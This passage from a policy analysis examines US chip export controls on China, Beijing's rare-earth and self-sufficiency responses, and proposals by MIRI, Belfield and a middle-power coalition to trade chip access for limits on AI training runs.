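The American government has explained the purpose of the controls fairly consistently. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". Squire Patton Boggs summarised the aims of the December 2024 rules as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry. The 2026 rule refers to threats to American national security and foreign policy. Feith told senators that the United States should deny China the chips, tools and cloud access it needs "to overtake us".

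The controls have had some success in achieving that aim. The main objection, which Liu and Lee (2026) make in *Strategic Stalemates*, is that they also push China towards self-sufficiency. Liu and Lee also argue that commercial AI chips do not qualify for the national security exception in world trade law. Feith answers the point about self-sufficiency by noting that China pursued self-reliance in high-speed rail, solar panels and batteries without comparable American controls. That shows that China would have sought self-reliance in chips anyway, but not that it would have tried as hard, and the controls have given Chinese developers a stronger reason to buy from Huawei.

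The controls are incomplete as pressure for a training limit because they don't specify what level of restraint would let China buy Blackwells again. The ozone treaty's members, by contrast, told China and India exactly what would end the trade ban. No American administration is known to have offered to relax the chip controls in return for a limit on training, and the only openly acknowledged exchange involving the controls was for magnets. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that they will last as long as China remains a rival.

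## China's countermeasures: rare earths, refused chips and domestic production

China has restricted exports of minerals that American industry depends on, which makes the chip controls more damaging to the United States. It has also turned away most of the chips that Washington agreed to sell, and is building up its own suppliers to reduce its need for foreign chips. A country that expects the controls to last has good reason to take these steps.

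### Rare earths as counter-leverage

In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, satellites and military equipment. Bloomberg's *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's expansion of chip controls. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China placed export controls on seven rare earth elements. That October it extended the controls to more elements, battery materials and equipment for processing rare earths.

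The October rules also covered products made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). The United States had long claimed similar power over foreign chips made with American tools.

Replacing Chinese supply is slow because China dominates refining even more than mining. In 2024 it mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths but produced 91 percent of the refined output, and an even larger share of the magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). A new mine elsewhere helps buyers little until someone also builds a refinery and a magnet factory, which takes years. The most exposed industries were electronics, cars and defence, including makers of guided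 missiles and drones.

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The main American concession was to suspend the Affiliates Rule, which BIS had issued a month earlier. BIS's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The Affiliates Rule extended the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, so that those organisations could no longer buy through subsidiaries. In exchange, China suspended its October measures, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). The suspended measures did not include the April controls, and the truce left the American chip controls in place.

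Mondaq's *United States And China Negotiate One-Year Trade Deal* (2025) lists the other terms. The United States lowered some tariffs, both sides paused port fees, and China promised to buy American soybeans and end its investigations of American chip companies.

China's leverage also discouraged new American restrictions for a while. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the Trump administration was holding back export controls and sanctions that might upset the truce, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage. In the joining condition, China had lowered $q$, the chance that a threatened penalty would be imposed.

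On 24 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027, two months longer than planned, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Both governments put the extension into effect on 9 November, the United States through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A week later Washington announced its rule on renting chips abroad. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November the ministry also extended the pause on the older minerals ban, to 27 January.

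Both suspensions were therefore still in force in early December, though neither side was satisfied. Bessent had complained that China was not keeping all its promises, and Washington was planning a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. The analyst Bonnie Glaser points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China still requires licences for these minerals and still forbids exports for American military use.

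China has made new controls more damaging to the United States, but it has not got the old ones lifted or prevented the rental rule. Its leverage will shrink if other governments pay for refineries. Rare earth refining is much easier to copy than ASML's lithography machines, so that leverage could shrink well before China can replace the chips it lacks.

### Why Beijing turned away permitted chips

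Washington allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales in July 2025. That month China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, hidden features that could let outsiders control a chip. State media called the H20 unsafe and outdated, and the government barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

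China was only slightly more open to the more powerful H200. Its planning agency approved no orders for months, then required its approval for each purchase. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent soon received about 10,000 each, but most of the chips the United States had licensed them to buy had to stay outside the mainland.

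By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. If those sales covered all 600,000 chips, the price would be $4,000 each, which is implausibly low. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the sales or the count is too high.

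Beijing said it worried that large imports of American chips would hold back its own chip industry and that the chips might be a security risk. It also had reason to doubt that the supply would last. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) points out that American officials can revoke an export licence at any time. They had blocked the H20 only three months before allowing it again.

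Chinese companies plainly want the H200, though the conclusion in *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (Burnham, 2025) that China does not want it may be roughly true of the government. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product that needs no special permission.

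A government that fears dependence will value foreign chips at less than its companies would pay for them, so offering chips to an outsider as a reward creates a smaller incentive $B$ than the market price suggests. Beijing has also been admitting H200s mainly for training, and wants companies to use Chinese chips to run their finished models. If foreign chips were the reward for accepting a training limit, the limit would restrict the main use for which Beijing is still willing to import them.

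Beijing might prefer a lasting change in US restrictions to a shipment of chips. In a syndicated article carried by NDTV, Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University, said that if Washington wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove export controls and blacklistings.

### What China can make for itself

Lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon, are China's weakest point in chipmaking. In 2026 it began low-volume production of its own immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which focus light through a layer of water and are a generation older than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. It plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with ASML's 130 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). TrendForce (2026) reported in July that some critical parts still come from Japan. China also has an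 EUV prototype, which has not made any chips.

In fabrication, SMIC has used imported DUV machines to make an advanced phone processor. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judges that the same process would not be viable for AI chips, because too few would work. Size is a large part of the reason. If defects fall at random on the silicon, the share of chips without any is

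$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where $D$ is the number of defects per square centimetre and $A$ is the chip's area. With an invented value of 0.3 for $D$, 74 percent of phone chips measuring one square centimetre would be free of defects, but only 17 percent of AI chips measuring six. (Designers can rescue some flawed chips by switching off the damaged parts.)

China's memory makers already produce HBM2, an early version of high-bandwidth memory, and planned to ship HBM3 by 2026, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, uses the newer HBM3E.

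Chip design is further along, but Huawei predicted that its chips would not match Nvidia's H200 until late 2027. DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's. In a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and received 16,000. Liang reportedly expected the shortage to last about three years.

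### Forecasts of self-sufficiency

Most dated forecasts concern lithography, since the other steps cannot expand far without it.

| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis (March 2026) | Fully Chinese-made by 2030 | "Pre-commercial" by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project (2026) | Large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips, 2032–38 | Large-scale production of 5-nanometre chips, 2037–44 |

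AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* reports Patel's prediction, along with a 2024 remark by ASML's chief executive that China was 10 to 15 years behind. The project bases its own forecast on ASML's history, using two methods. The first uses the time the whole industry took, which was 23 years from the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 to TSMC's commercial production of 5-nanometre chips with EUV in 2020. The start of China's own effort could be dated to 2015 or 2021, so the same interval would end in 2038 or 2044. The second method compares China's 2025 prototype with similar machines that ASML had in 2006 or 2008. Those came 14 or 12 years before TSMC's 5-nanometre production, so China would reach that stage in 2039 or 2037.

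The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. ASML's EUV machines could have been called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. China could therefore have a pre-commercial machine by 2030, as Patel expects, and still be a decade from using it to make chips in bulk. A few working machines would get news coverage but would not change China's supply of AI chips much.

Forecasters also have to judge how far ASML's history applies to China. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked, and they can hire ASML's former staff, steal its designs and take apart its older machines. The state is funding the work generously, and AI may speed up some of the research. But ASML had suppliers that already led the world in lenses and lasers, and customers such as TSMC that tested its machines at scale. AI Futures Project notes that Chinese companies make less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings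 that even older DUV machines need.

The start of DUV production in 2026 is consistent with the longer forecast, which puts China's best machine of 2025 level with ASML's best of 2007, two years before ASML shipped the first machine in its main immersion line. A few Chinese machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 would roughly match that schedule.

### Whether controls speed up substitution

Chinese toolmakers provide some of the best evidence for Liu and Lee's objection that controls push China towards self-sufficiency. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had dared to run a Chinese lithography machine in its factory. SMIC has since tested one, and sales of Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools have jumped as the controls cut off foreign ones. In March 2026 leaders of SMIC and other chip companies responded to American sanctions by calling for a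 national effort to create a Chinese ASML, according to TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030?* (2026).

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues that gives the critics some support. In the model, very strict controls speed up the rival's innovation, while very loose ones let the rival get around them. But both sides could accept the model and still disagree about whether the real controls are too strict.

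Defenders reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It founded its main lithography company in 2002 and adopted its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, seven years before the first American limits on AI chips. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, also argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026) that the controls hurt more over time, because each generation of models needs more chips. In one projection, Huawei's production capacity falls from 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2 percent in 2027, even though Huawei is growing.

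The H200 affair is awkward for both supporters and opponents of a ban on chip sales to China. The Trump administration hoped that Nvidia's sales would take customers from Chinese chipmakers and slow them down. Beijing evidently feared the same, which suggests that a ban does help Huawei. But Beijing could refuse the chips, so lifting the ban did not slow Huawei.

Banning chip exports to China gives Huawei customers, while banning exports of chipmaking tools limits how many chips it can make for them. So far the limit on tools seems to matter more, because Huawei cannot fill the orders it already has. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* is probably right that export controls have seldom stopped a technology from eventually spreading, but a ten-year delay could be enough for a coalition.

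### The shrinking value of an offer

China now has roughly two million H100-equivalents, so a coalition's offer of two million more would double its compute. If China's own factories raised that stock to ten million, the same offer would add only a fifth. The offer may keep or even gain value over the next few years if McGuire is right that the shortage is getting worse. Its value will probably fall from around 2030 on the shorter forecast, or from the mid-2030s on the longer one. The Chinese government can see these forecasts too, and as the country gets closer to supplying itself, the government can ask for more or wait longer.

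The coalition also has to decide how quickly to deliver the chips. China would benefit most from early deliveries, while it is still short of chips. But once the chips have arrived, the coalition has less to withhold if China breaks the training limit. Spreading deliveries over ten years would leave the coalition with chips to withhold for longer, but China may no longer need them in the later years.

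## Proposals to reserve advanced chips for members

The American controls deny China chips and set no conditions for restoring access. Two proposals would set such conditions by reserving advanced chips for states that accept rules on training. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict AI hardware to states that halt progress towards superintelligence. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a milder "Secure Chips Agreement" that would let states buy advanced chips once an international agency had certified their AI regulation.

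### MIRI's draft: chips for states that stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025, proposes limits on training runs that depend on their size. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must show officials its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. Members ban larger runs, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology. Further training of existing models has a stricter cap of 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many are public. Members could not stop people from using those models, but they could try to stop large modifications.

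Members would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Exceeding the training limit on 16 H100s would take about two years, which makes a forbidden run on unregistered chips impractical. The registration threshold may be hard to enforce, however. MIRI expects governments to find clusters of 10,000 H100s fairly easily, but it is unsure about clusters of 1,000 and thinks those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Its timetable would not register the smallest clusters until the second year, despite the 120-day deadline.

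Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but each sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a factory can supply a state with chips for many years after that state leaves the agreement. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. They would also need authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made on a 28-nanometre or finer process, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops.

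MIRI would add its import bans on outsiders' AI services. Like the ozone treaty's trade ban, these would protect members' firms and so give members a commercial reason to carry out the threat. Members would also have to stop their people and companies from funding, hosting, teaching or supplying prohibited research anywhere. This would apply to researchers abroad too, so someone who moved to an outside state to continue such work would risk arrest. Few people are involved, since the draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. MIRI would also pay for some of them to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

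In return, members could keep using AI chips under supervision, including to run existing models, and could use the coalition's clusters for beneficial applications. Poorer members would get technical help and have part of their costs paid. The founders would pay for most of the monitoring in the early years, when it costs the most.

A member could leave with twelve months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still be subject to the agreement's clauses on sabotage and seizure.

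### Belfield's agreement: chips for states that regulate

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes a system modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty's members may not export nuclear material to states that do not meet the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Under the proposal, a new AI agency would set standards for regulating the largest training runs, and states that did not meet those standards could not import advanced AI chips in large quantities. A state that later complied could apply to join.

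The standards would apply to runs above roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would notify their government before starting, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and let outsiders test it before release. Regulators might eventually refuse a run that looked too dangerous, but the proposal does not cap the size of runs. The agency would also have a duty to promote frontier AI, as the IAEA promotes nuclear power. To support a training limit, the agency would have to make the limit one of its standards.

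Belfield would build the system in steps, starting with a registry of advanced chips. The registry could rely on reports from just six companies. Audits and custody records would follow, making the last recorded holder accountable for a missing chip. Chipmakers would then add security features to the chips, and exporters would require certification only after that. Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. That may be too slow in China's case, since the coalition's leverage over it could start to shrink around 2030.

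| | MIRI's draft | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What an entrant must do | Ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, register clusters above 16 H100s, restrict research on general AI and AI chips | Regulate the largest runs to the agency's standards and track advanced chips |
| Who judges it | A technical body that answers to the United States and China | An international agency, probably made up of American allies at first |
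| What it may buy | AI chips; chipmaking equipment if both the United States and China agree | Advanced AI chips in large quantities |
| What else it gets | Shared clusters, technical help, help with costs | Help with skills and computing infrastructure |
| What an outsider loses | AI chips, chipmaking equipment, most other modern chips, sales of AI services to members | Large quantities of advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them |

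MIRI asks much more of states that join. Its draft agreement restricts research into making AI chips and designing better ones, which may burden China more than the training ban. China would have to stop its work on extreme ultraviolet lithography or put it under international control, and it could buy ASML's machines only if Washington agreed. Nvidia would face the same restriction on new designs, but it already has the better chips. Beijing turned away Nvidia's H200 chips partly because it feared depending on foreign supply, and this agreement would make that dependence permanent.

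Belfield asks less, but the same paper also proposes an AI project run by the United States with its allies and leading companies. The project might get the newest chips first or even exclusively, and China could not take part because of the risk of espionage. If that project went ahead, certification might give China access only to older chips.

### With the United States and China both inside

MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every state joining. If the United States and China are both members, this seems right for most other countries, which could not make advanced chips themselves. Most countries with many chips also depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. MIRI estimates that even a bilateral agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere would hold for a couple of years before the next state caught up. The coalition could use that time to bring in other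 states, while outsiders struggled to replace chips that wore out.

Refusing to sell new chips to outsiders would not affect the chips they already own, so the coalition would still have to deal with those. By MIRI's figures, 1,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and 100 reach it in about four months. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 18 percent of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, nearly twice China's share. MIRI therefore calls it vital that every country with a very large number of chips join, so partial membership is enough only if the states that stay out have few chips.

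The harder assumption is that both leading powers join early. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) defends it with examples of rivals that united against a common enemy. Britain allied itself with the Soviet Union against Hitler, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. MIRI imagines that one of the two powers is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that the other has serious doubts about continuing.

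These wartime alliances are a weak guide to AI. Japan was already invading China, and neither Chinese party could hope to benefit from the invasion. A government that leads in AI, however, may see the technology as both a danger and a way to win. MIRI accepts that people could object that the threat is neither clear nor external, but expects the threat to become clearer with time. As of December 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing is nearly as alarmed as the plan requires.

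### If China stays out

Denying China more chips would not keep it under the draft's low ceiling, even if the coalition controlled every chokepoint in the chip supply chain, because China already has far too many. MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a paused United States in about six months. After that, China could pull ahead of a coalition that had promised not to advance.

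Members could respond by setting a much higher ceiling, close to the largest training run that China could manage with its limited chips. That would slow AI development somewhat and keep the coalition from falling far behind. But members would then be training the kind of models that MIRI wants to prevent.

MIRI's other penalties would also work less well against China. Banning imports of its AI services would not keep out models whose weights anyone can download. MIRI suggests restricting outsiders' access to raw materials for the AI supply chain, but China refines most of the world's magnet rare earths and could hurt members more by withholding supplies than they could hurt it. Members' firms would lose a lot of business under the ban on ordinary modern chips, which gives Beijing reason to doubt that members would maintain it.

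Belfield designed the Secure Chips Agreement with this case in mind, expecting the agency to start without China because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls and fear of spying. Belfield argues that the agreement would still treat China better than the existing controls do, since it offers a way to end them. That is an improvement if China believes that an agency of American allies would ever certify it. China has reason to doubt this, because the missile regime kept it out even after it had copied the members' control list.

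### If the United States stays out

Denying chips would be least effective against the United States, which already has most of the world's AI compute on its territory and could train frontier models for years without receiving another chip from abroad. AI chips usually stay in service for a few years, so that stock would eventually shrink, but far too slowly to protect a coalition that had stopped training.

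The suppliers also seem unlikely to cooperate. MIRI proposes that Taiwan follow the agreement without signing it, much as Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. But if the United States stayed outside the agreement, Taiwan would be withholding chips from the country it relies on for protection to support an agreement led by China, which claims its territory. Belfield thinks that US allies could slow a purely American AI project by withholding chips, talent and energy, but doubts that those in East Asia could do without American defence.

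The United States could also retaliate by withholding its chipmaking tools, which could stop chip production for everyone. That would at least limit new compute, but the United States would still have by far the largest share of existing compute. Market access would then be the only one of MIRI's incentives and penalties with much influence on it, and American companies earn enough at home to survive losing some access to foreign markets.

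### Rules that outsiders never accepted

Both proposals would penalise states for ignoring rules they had not agreed to. MIRI justifies this by arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so other states have a right to defend themselves. A government that does not believe in the danger will not find this persuasive.

Joining would not give most states much say either. In MIRI's draft, only the United States and China sit on the executive council, and any amendment they agree on binds every member. Either country can also veto a surprise inspection, including one on its own territory. MIRI responds to this weakness by noting that both would run their own intelligence efforts and receive all the agreement's monitoring data. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version written to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council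 of 15 that can order an inspection by majority vote. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and the rest to elected states. All members would pay for the agency under this version, whereas the council's two members fund the regular budget in MIRI's other draft. A country such as India might well prefer to pay and have a chance of being elected to the council.

Belfield acknowledges that large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent being shut out, and that critics have long called the Non-Proliferation Treaty unfair for similar reasons. Belfield replies that American controls already restrict the chip trade and are likely to continue, so a published route to access would be an improvement. The IAEA also began with modest safeguards and now has 178 members. The EU's aviation charge is a less encouraging precedent, since the EU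 offered to exempt states that had their own measures and no large country accepted.

### Falling compute needs

MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After $t$ years, matching a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore take

$$C(t) = \frac{10^{24}}{3^{t}}\ \text{FLOP}$$

After four years, matching what the agreement originally allowed only under inspection would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The largest cluster that nobody has to register, 16 H100s, could perform that in nine days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven on its own.

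This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training. The agreement's director-general could also lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, but would need the council's approval to keep them there. These measures bind only members, but MIRI expects that an outsider with little compute would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage through better algorithms, since the research itself requires chips. That is reasonable for a small country, but less so for China, which has enough chips for a great deal of research, or the United States, which has the most. Belfield's plan has the same weakness, and Belfield concedes that it would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training made huge clusters unnecessary.

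### Joining for the chips and then leaving

A state could join, stock up on chips and withdraw. MIRI's main safeguards are the veto on equipment sales, a possible cap on how many AI chips the world makes each year, and the twelve-month process of giving up hardware. The last seems unlikely to work for a large state, because a government that has decided to resume training has little reason to spend its final year as a member destroying the hardware it needs. MIRI admits that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted severe sanctions to build its nuclear weapons.

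The draft mentions stronger options but does not adopt them. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters, or chips could need regular approval from several states to keep working. MIRI thinks chip security good enough to resist a capable state would take another two to five years to develop. Such controls would also make the chips less attractive to Beijing, which summoned Nvidia in 2025 over much milder suspicions about the H20.

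Belfield relies more on chips becoming obsolete. AI chips improve so quickly that a state cut off from new ones soon falls behind. But this works best while everyone is racing to develop AI. If members have stopped large training runs, and especially if they have also stopped designing better chips, a state that leaves with a few hundred thousand old chips does not need newer ones to overtake the remaining members.

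The notice period also has to serve two conflicting purposes. Finke recommends four months for reacting to an outsider, while MIRI recommends twelve for disarming the state that leaves. Under MIRI's rules, a member that saw an outsider catching up would have to surrender its own clusters before it could compete. Leaving would therefore be useless as a defence, which should hold the agreement together, but a state that fears being overtaken would be more hesitant to join.

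### Whether an agency could certify China

Belfield's agreement depends on how well each state polices its own companies. In China, regulators answer to the Communist Party, and local officials often have a stake in the firms they oversee. During a clean-air campaign that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspectors. A city government could easily shield its leading AI company in the same way.

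An agency could avoid much of this problem by asking whether inspectors can check what companies do, instead of whether the regulator is independent. China's civil nuclear industry is a promising precedent, because its regulators belong to Party-led ministries but still work with IAEA inspectors. MIRI's draft relies less on domestic regulators, since American inspectors would have to approve medium-sized training runs in person. But China and the United States would each have to let the other's inspectors into their data centres. Certifying the United States might be no easier than certifying China while the American president calls the danger a hoax.

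### When the limits would end

A state deciding whether to join also needs to know how long it would give up the gains from more powerful AI. MIRI's draft has no end date, and MIRI says the halt might last decades. MIRI suggests that members could lift the restrictions once researchers had a record of several years of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) and agreed on methods that work, but it leaves the details open.

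Finke surveyed comparable treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that included conditions for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early. Finke thinks an AI agreement needs more than that, because members would give up large economic benefits and their views of the risk could change quickly.

A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies would spend the final months preparing to expand as soon as it passed. A panel of experts could follow the danger more closely, though governments might disagree with its judgement and resent having to obey it. Finke recommends combining the two. The limit would run for a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for safe development. States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

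A fixed first period would make joining less risky for China, since it would know when the terms were due for review. The length matters because China is making progress in producing its own chips. If a five-year period began in 2027, the review would come in 2032, when, on the shorter forecast, China might already need foreign chips less. The coalition would then have less to offer in return for new conditions. A ten-year period would delay that problem, but it would be harder to get China to agree to it.

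## The proposal for middle powers to press the United States and China

MIRI's draft works best if the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, join early. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a 2025 plan, proposes that middle powers form a coalition with both countries initially outside it. Middle powers are states such as Japan, Germany and South Korea, which have economic or technological weight but do not lead in frontier AI.

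The plan comes from the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the same authors, argues that a middle power has little chance of winning a race to superintelligence and cannot stop one alone. The remaining strategy, which the paper calls "Vassal's Wager", is to side with a superpower and hope to keep its sovereignty. For this to work, the superpower would have to win without losing control of its AI or starting a major war, and then respect its allies' sovereignty when nobody could force it to.

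### How the agreement would work

The plan relies on a separate set of rules for limits and inspections, such as those in MIRI's draft, and adds a way to press other states into accepting them.

The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. Until then, a government could sign without having to penalise anyone. The threshold makes sense given Hagen and Schneider's warning about retaliation against small clubs, but it doesn't protect early signatories, because Washington or Beijing could threaten them just for signing.

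Once the agreement was in force, members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. The agreement would also list thresholds in AI research and set harsher penalties for non-members that crossed each one, rising from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

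All members would impose each penalty at the same time. An outsider would know in advance what penalty it would face for crossing a threshold, and no single government would have to act first and face retaliation alone. This should raise $q$ in the joining condition by making the threat more believable.

### Who could bring it into force

In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (2026), Capri, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore, suggests that Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Italy and the Nordic countries could form the core of a coalition on AI safety, with Australia, Canada and Japan in important supporting roles. The table gives the combined shares of this group and of three larger ones, using rounded International Monetary Fund and United Nations estimates for 2025.

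| Signatories | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Capri's group | 23% | 6% |
| The whole EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia | 31% | 10% |
| The second group and India | 34% | 27% |
| The second group and Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico | 36% | 20% |

Capri's group already passes the GDP threshold, but even the much larger second group has only half the required population. Adding India alone would make up the shortfall. Without India, the coalition would need several of the world's most populous developing countries, and the four in the last row are only just enough. None of them makes advanced chips, and most have more urgent diplomatic priorities than frontier AI. The ozone treaty's members used a fund to persuade India and China to join, and this coalition would probably need something similar to attract new members.

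The plan also needs someone to go first. Gabriel Alfour, who posted the plan online, has written that a single G20 country could once have made a ban on superintelligence its priority, but that it is now hard to imagine one country leading this way.

### Why a superpower might change sides

Under the proposal, the coalition is expected to gain momentum as it grows, much as the ozone treaty did. Eventually, one superpower would see that it could turn the whole coalition's restrictions on its rival by joining. The rival, left almost alone outside the coalition, would then join too.

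The United States has less reason to join than China does. Its export controls already keep most advanced chips out of China, so joining would add fairly little to the pressure on its rival. China already does without most of these chips, and it would gain much more by joining because the Dutch, Taiwanese, Korean and Japanese suppliers would then be on its side against the United States.

That makes China more likely to move first, which would put several states that the United States protects in a bloc with its main rival. China would also have to stop its largest training runs while the United States, with about seven times as much compute, could continue. China would want to see the penalties slow American developers before it gave up its own chance of winning.

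### What the chipmaking states could withhold

The coalition's strongest leverage over the United States is the chip supply chain, where four governments matter most. The timings below are rough estimates because nobody has tried this.

| Government | What it could stop | When American developers would notice | What its firms need from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Sales and servicing of ASML's lithography machines | A year or more for sales; weeks or months for servicing | Light sources that ASML builds in San Diego |
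| Taiwan | TSMC's processors and advanced packaging | Weeks to a few months | Tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA; design software |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung | A few months, as stocks ran down | Many of the same tools |
| Japan | Silicon wafers and photoresists (light-sensitive coatings) | A few months, as stocks ran down | Fairly little for materials; more for chipmaking tools |

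If the Dutch refused to sell new machines, the effect would take the longest to appear, because a chipmaker needs many months to install them and bring them into production. Refusing to service existing machines would have an effect sooner. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, compares the possible effect in China with that of a Chinese block on exports from the chipmaker Nexperia, which left carmakers short of chips within weeks. But most of ASML's best machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the Dutch would have to disable their fellow members' factories to affect Nvidia. The United States could also stop ASML from making new extreme ultraviolet machines by withholding the light sources.

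Taiwan could do the most damage soonest. TSMC's Arizona plant produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, but the chips still had to be packaged in Taiwan. Amkor, an American packaging company, does not expect its new Arizona plant to start production until 2028. Intel packages chips in New Mexico and could take over some of the work, but Nvidia would probably have to adapt its designs.

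The United States has a large memory supplier of its own, Micron, but Micron has made most of its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan and Japan. South Korea, Taiwan and Japan could therefore stop nearly all of the world's supply of this memory by acting together. If only one of them acted, factories in the other two could fill the gap.

Japan would be the hardest of the four to retaliate against in kind, because its chemical companies depend less on American parts. It tried something similar in 2019, when it restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korea responded by building up its own producers, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. The United States could also build up its own producers, and with far more money, though qualifying a new photoresist for the most advanced factories takes time.

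### How much a cutoff would achieve

None of this affects the chips that American companies already have. If China's two million H100-equivalents are about a tenth of the world's AI compute, the 72 percent in the United States comes to about 14 million. Suppose one developer controls a tenth of those and uses them at 40 percent of their peak speed. The time it needs for a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP is

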